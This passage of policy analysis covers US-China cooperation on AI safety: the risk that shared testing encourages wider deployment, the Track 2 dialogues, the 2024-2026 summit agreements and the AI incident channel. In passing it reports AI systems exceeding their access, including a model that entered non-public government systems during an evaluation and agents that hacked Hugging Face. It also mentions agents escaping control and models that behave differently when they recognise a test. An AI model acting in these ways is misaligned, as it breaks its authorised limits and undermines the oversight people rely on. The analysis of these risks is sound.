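A hypothetical example shows how the second effect can outweigh the first. Suppose a rival fields 100 systems, each with a 0.2% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, so the expected number of accidents is 0.2 a year. Shared testing methods then halve the chance for each system, but the rival's commanders trust the improved systems and field 300 of them. The expected number of accidents rises to 0.3 a year.

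| Case | Systems | Chance of an accident for each | Expected accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 100 | 0.2% | 0.2 |
| Help, and the rival fields more | 300 | 0.1% | 0.3 |
| No help, but the rival fields more anyway | 300 | 0.2% | 0.6 |

Each system has become safer, yet the expected number of accidents has risen by half. If accidents are independent, the chance of at least one in the year rises from about 18% to about 26%.

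The break-even point here is 200 systems. More generally, if help cuts the accident rate by a fraction r, the expected number of accidents falls only if the fleet grows by a factor of less than 1 / (1 − r). Doubling the fleet cancels out a 50% cut, while cancelling out a 90% cut requires a fleet ten times as large. Smaller safety improvements therefore take less extra deployment to cancel out.

The last row of the table matters most for policy. If the rival would field 300 systems with or without help, help reduces expected accidents from 0.6 to 0.3. Whether help is dangerous therefore depends on whether unreliability was keeping the rival from fielding more systems.

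Imbrie and Kania fear that militaries will rush untested systems into service. A military that does this isn't waiting for better reliability, so help would mostly make its weapons safer, but it also has little interest in safety talks. A more careful military would be a better partner for engagement, but it would also be more likely to field more weapons if testing improved.

Hatz's review describes a formal model by Stafford and colleagues that has a similar result. The model combines the security dilemma of a nuclear arms race with features of a patent race. They found that investing in safety can increase risk by encouraging faster deployment of less mature systems, and that competition is especially dangerous when the competitors are closely matched. The second finding is more worrying for the United States and China than for the United States and Russia, because Russia, by McNamara's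 account, is well behind both in AI.

Counting accidents also leaves out the danger from weapons that work. A rival with 300 dependable drones would be a stronger opponent in a war, so an American official could accept every figure in the table and still refuse to help.

### Choosing what to share

Three later analyses look for topics where rivals can help each other without much of this risk. All three concern AI in general, so their results may not fully apply to weapons.

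In January 2025 RAND concluded that it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation altogether. The alternatives it gave include exchanging frameworks for managing risk, red lines that mark when a system's abilities or behaviour deserve more concern, and lessons from running a safety institute. The United States might gain from such exchanges. All three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, and in September 2026 the two governments agreed to a direct line on that subject.

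RAND considers the reply that Chinese researchers will discover most of the same techniques anyway. It partly agrees, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter if progress becomes much faster. It also admits that non-technical help can have some of the seatbelt effect, because a good procedure for managing risk may give a government the confidence to deploy.

Bucknall and colleagues did not rule out technical work. In April 2025 they identified four risks of cooperating on AI safety research:

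- The work may advance the most capable AI systems everywhere.
- It may help the rival more than it helps one's own side.
- It may expose other secrets, such as the weak points of a country's digital infrastructure.
- It may give a partner the chance to do deliberate harm.

They then considered four areas of research against these risks.

| Area | What limits the risk | What could still go wrong |
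|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | They mostly confirm claims that a party has already made | Inspectors in a data centre could learn about its hardware and security |
| Protocols | The parties write down what they already know | A state could shape a standard to suit itself |
| Infrastructure | Partners can more easily notice what a rival does on a shared system | The same tools and computing power can serve other research |
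| Evaluations | Some subjects, such as biased content, are not sensitive | Methods that bring out a model's full abilities could leak |

They judged verification mechanisms and protocols the most suitable for cooperation, but did not say that rivals should avoid the rest. Cooperation on verification has a Cold War precedent in the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to check compliance with nuclear agreements. Countries are more likely to trust a method they helped develop.

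Imbrie and Kania ask directly for shared testing methods but for few promises that another government could check, so protocols are the more useful of the two for their purposes.

Guest and Williams's list of topics for Track 2 talks mostly concerns governance, such as how developers assess risk before releasing a model, which dangers need an international response and how to keep dangerous AI from spreading to other countries. They also allow some technical subjects, including anomaly detection (spotting when a system is behaving in a potentially hazardous way) and how to test for abilities that would help a misaligned system escape oversight. RAND's advice would exclude both, and Bucknall and colleagues count evaluations among the harder areas.

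The topics that all three analyses favour are safe largely because they give a rival little that it doesn't already have. The PAL, by contrast, was valuable because it gave the Soviet Union a device it could use. The nearest AI equivalent may be a tool that monitors a system from outside and can stop it, like the supervisory algorithms in the brief. Bucknall and colleagues think cooperation on evaluating such control and supervision tools avoids some of the risks of testing the models themselves, including the risk of advancing a rival's strategic capabilities. An exchange could therefore start with how well a supervisory tool detects faults, without discussing the weapon it supervises.

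## What US-China talks have produced since 2019

In October 2019, two months before the brief came out, the Brookings Institution think tank in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing opened a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security, one of the conversations the brief called for. The US and Chinese governments did not hold official talks on AI until 2024, and then let them lapse for two years.

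### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

Two of the American participants, Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, used to work in government. Hass worked on a state visit by Xi Jinping, and Edelman worked on technology and cyber security. Xiao Qian, a participant on the Chinese side, is deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and appeared with Edelman at a United Nations conference in Geneva in 2026.

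The members look for where the two countries' policies might overlap, and either government can take up an idea, ignore it or deny any connection with it. Edelman told a Brookings podcast in July 2026 that serving officials have no time for hundred-hour discussions and fifty-page studies, so they rely on outsiders to explore new directions. Hass described progress as "very jagged", with some meetings seeming to achieve nothing before the talks suddenly become more productive.

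The two institutions have published work on military AI, shared terminology and, in 2026, non-state actors such as terrorists and criminal hackers. The brief is mainly about other risks, but the risk from non-state actors is probably easier to discuss because neither government wants a terrorist group to design a biological weapon.

There is little evidence that the dialogue has influenced either government. The strongest possible example is the incident channel, a direct line for AI emergencies that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026. Four months earlier, Xiao had called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommended narrow steps, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), a newsletter article. Her list included technical exchanges on safety evaluation, scenario exercises, talks on terminology and a way to communicate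 about AI incidents. But Cai Cuihong of Fudan University proposed incident reporting and crisis communication the same week, and any diplomat familiar with the Cold War hotline could have had the same idea. Deniability also makes the dialogue's influence hard to trace, since a government that adopts an idea has no reason to say where it came from. Edelman said only that he hoped the dialogue had given officials better ideas than they would otherwise have had.

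Other unofficial talks have multiplied. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat and a fellow at the AI governance research centre GovAI, cites a count of 12 Track 2 dialogues between China and the West. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023, mainly bring together scientists, among them Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines for AI development, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. This series focuses more on advanced general-purpose AI than on weapons.

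### Geneva and the nuclear statement

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans wanted to discuss technical risks and the misuse of AI, but the Chinese delegation used the meeting to object to American restrictions on China's technology industry. Hass called the talks "shambolic" and blamed the preparation, because the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and the result. His criticism does not establish whether a better prepared meeting would have made more progress.

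On 16 November 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the clearest case of both governments publicly endorsing a point close to the brief's central concern. The affirmation is narrow, since a leader who makes the final decision may still act on a false warning from a machine. Neither government offered the other a way to check compliance.

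Sun Chenghao, another Tsinghua scholar, wants to build on the statement. He thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications is unrealistic, so he proposes mutually acceptable red lines and more detailed rules for assessing risk. He would also extend the consensus to other nuclear powers, including Russia.

### The agreements of May and September 2026

After President Donald Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two countries would set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but it published no agenda. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and that talks could start within four to eight weeks.

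China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led trade talks in New York on 20 September that also covered AI. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Bessent hoped for a common understanding of the main risks, including AI agents that escape control, and expected senior officials to meet again in Shenzhen in about two months, according to the Hong Kong outlet now財經's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

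Xi made a state visit to Washington later that week. The governments agreed to create the incident channel and to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The memorandum could prove the most useful of these for the brief's purposes, since the accidents that Imbrie and Kania feared would involve military units, not laboratories. China's one-page statement on the visit gave few details.

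The two governments used different names for the technology. According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence". Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, used "artificial intelligence" in its announcement, *Urgent* (2026). The difference is harmless if the terms are synonyms here, but people commonly use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than humans, and a channel limited to those would exclude a fault in an ordinary warning system or drone.

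Washington also limited the dialogue's scope. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said the talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

### Who would answer the incident channel

Nobody outside the two governments seems to know who staffs the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November 2026, public statements named no office on either side and did not explain what should happen after an alert.

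Staffing matters because a hotline can go unanswered. When a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States in 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his counterpart through the Defense Telephone Link, which the two countries had set up for crises, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Kimmel warns that an AI hotline could also go unused during a politically sensitive incident.

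The governments have not publicly defined an incident either. The United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that amount to national security threats, but each side would still have to judge which incidents qualify. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. An American official could reasonably see no need to tell Beijing about this, while a Chinese official might want to know immediately that the model could gain such access.

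Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to alert each other and a common understanding of how to respond. An alert could therefore increase suspicion. If Washington warned that a runaway American model was breaking into Chinese networks, Beijing would have to decide whether the warning described a real accident or was a cover story. Alerts also reveal what a country's models can do, so both governments have a reason to report late or omit details.

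Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, has suggested starting with "selective sharing", in which officials would exchange limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, before trying to negotiate what each side must disclose. This would give them practice using the channel while giving up little, but it would not show whether either side would use the channel for an incident that embarrassed its own government.

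### Shenzhen and the session due in November

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Chinese public summaries did not list those subjects.

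Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is unclear whether officials held the separate AI session due that month. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) records Xi's call for the two countries to communicate more on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Neither it nor the Reuters report of Bessent's remarks the next day mentions the session. The leaders clearly discussed AI, but their discussion was very different from specialists comparing how they test models.

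Bessent said Trump and Xi had reached a new agreement that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the interview, he first said the agreement applied to "any military decisions", then to "major military actions", and finally to the launch of a "major military operation".

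The broadest version would bar a patrol drone from choosing by itself to fire on a boat, but the narrowest would allow it if a person had ordered the patrol or nobody considered the patrol a major operation. Inadvertent escalation is likely to start with an encounter this small. Bessent also did not define involvement, which could include a person approving a machine's list of targets in a few seconds.

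Xinhua's account of the meeting includes Xi's more general call for human control but no military agreement. As of 28 November, neither side had explained how the pledge would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. For now, it is safer to treat the pledge as an understanding described by the American side than as a joint commitment like the one made in Lima. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

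### What veterans of official talks expect

Before the September summit, Kimmel polled 13 people for the newsletter ChinaTalk about what an official AI safety dialogue could achieve. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden. The other six worked on Track 2 dialogues or AI safety.

Each respondent rated twelve topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility and value. Feasibility was the chance that a government dialogue would lead to meaningful progress, given the many ways US-China talks fail. Value was the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

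Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation was valuable. The former officials, however, put only two topics above 50% feasibility: nuclear risk, and the use of new AI models to find and close security holes in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, four topics led:

- AI help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons
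- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- renewed talks on nuclear risk

The former officials' caution fits the record Kimmel sets out. China suspended several military, law enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. The NATO bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade and the collision of a US EP-3 aircraft with a Chinese jet had earlier led to similar breaks. In 2015 the two governments promised not to support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. The promise depended on judging intent, which neither trusted the other to do, and it did not last. Talks on nuclear risk had an existing agreement to build on, and both countries use open-source software, which neither owns.

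The poll is small, and Kimmel recruited largely through professional contacts. If a rating of 1 means 0% and a rating of 5 means 100%, one former official changing a score from 2 to 4 would move the group's average by about seven percentage points, so a topic just below the line could easily have landed above it. The gap between the two groups is more informative than the exact ranking because it appeared on almost every topic. It doesn't show which group is right, since the former officials have seen more talks fail, but most of those talks were about other subjects.

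### The sceptics' case and the replies

Some sceptics suspect that China comes to safety talks mainly to seek relief from American chip controls, and the Geneva meeting lends some support to that view. Kimmel responds that export controls belong in economic channels, away from the safety agenda. That separation is now hard to keep because He and Bessent discussed AI in the trade consultations.

Even so, China had won no obvious relief from US export controls by November 2026. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including those rented in overseas data centres. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy under licence. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over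 AI chips and export controls remained unresolved after the summit. Washington could evidently tighten controls and talk about safety in the same week, the mixture of competition and cooperation that Imbrie and Kania recommended.

A second complaint concerns openness. Kimmel accepts that China hesitates to offer the transparency and restraint that arms control requires, and compares this to its nuclear policy, in which China appears to be racing for parity before it will negotiate. Cai supports reciprocal exchanges on incidents and testing methods, but writes that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States alone defines.

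At a Brookings event in October 2026, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a framework for AI at this stage. He said the two countries perceive the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need. He preferred to discuss standards, principles and guidelines. At the same event, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued that technical exchanges could improve safety without binding limits. His examples were how to evaluate the risk of losing control of a system and how to test models that behave differently once they recognise a test (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026). Such exchanges avoid the problem of verifying restraint, but RAND has warned that technical help can strengthen a rival.

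Sceptics also doubt that either government wants results. Long negotiations preserve the status quo, which suits Beijing in some fields. Kimmel concedes that both governments may have reasons to talk and do nothing, since an AI dialogue adds material to a thin summit statement, makes the hosts look responsible and can delay binding rules. Critics of Beijing also cite its slow enforcement of earlier cyber and trade commitments, and distillation, in which developers train a model on a rival's output. Kimmel calls these fair points but replies that the two countries still share several dangers, and that exchanging information about them has little downside.

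The hardest objection to answer is that the institutions are weak. One crisis over Taiwan can stop an official dialogue, and no single American body leads on the subject. The Brookings-Tsinghua talks have lasted better, but their members can't answer a hotline or give orders to an army. Chan argued in October that official talks matter partly because they show approval from Beijing's top leaders, which lets people on the Chinese side engage. He and Sheehan hoped the November meeting would produce a structured, continuing dialogue and a way to communicate about fast-moving cross-border incidents. These were modest goals, but the November session has not been confirmed, so it is too early to say that the governments have met them.

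### Which of the brief's measures the two countries have tried

| Measure | Tried? | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Common definitions | Unofficially | Brookings and Tsinghua have published shared terms, but the governments use different names for the technology |
| Translating and reviewing research | Partly | Researchers collaborate, mostly without direction from governments |
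| Track 2 and Track 1.5 talks | Yes | Many dialogues exist, with little proof of influence |
| Shared testing methods | Planned | Bessent expected an exchange about advanced models, and neither side has confirmed one |
| AI in nuclear and cyber dialogues | Partly | The leaders made a nuclear statement in 2024, but the 2026 AI talks began alongside trade talks |
| Sharing selected safety research | No public sign | The announced agreements do not include it |

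The resemblance to the brief does not show that Imbrie and Kania caused any of this. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue and crisis hotlines both predate the brief. By 2026 both governments also had more immediate reasons to talk. OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which Bessent discussed when describing the planned dialogue, and officials in both countries worried about terrorists or criminals using powerful models. Those concerns would probably have put AI on the summit agenda even without the brief.
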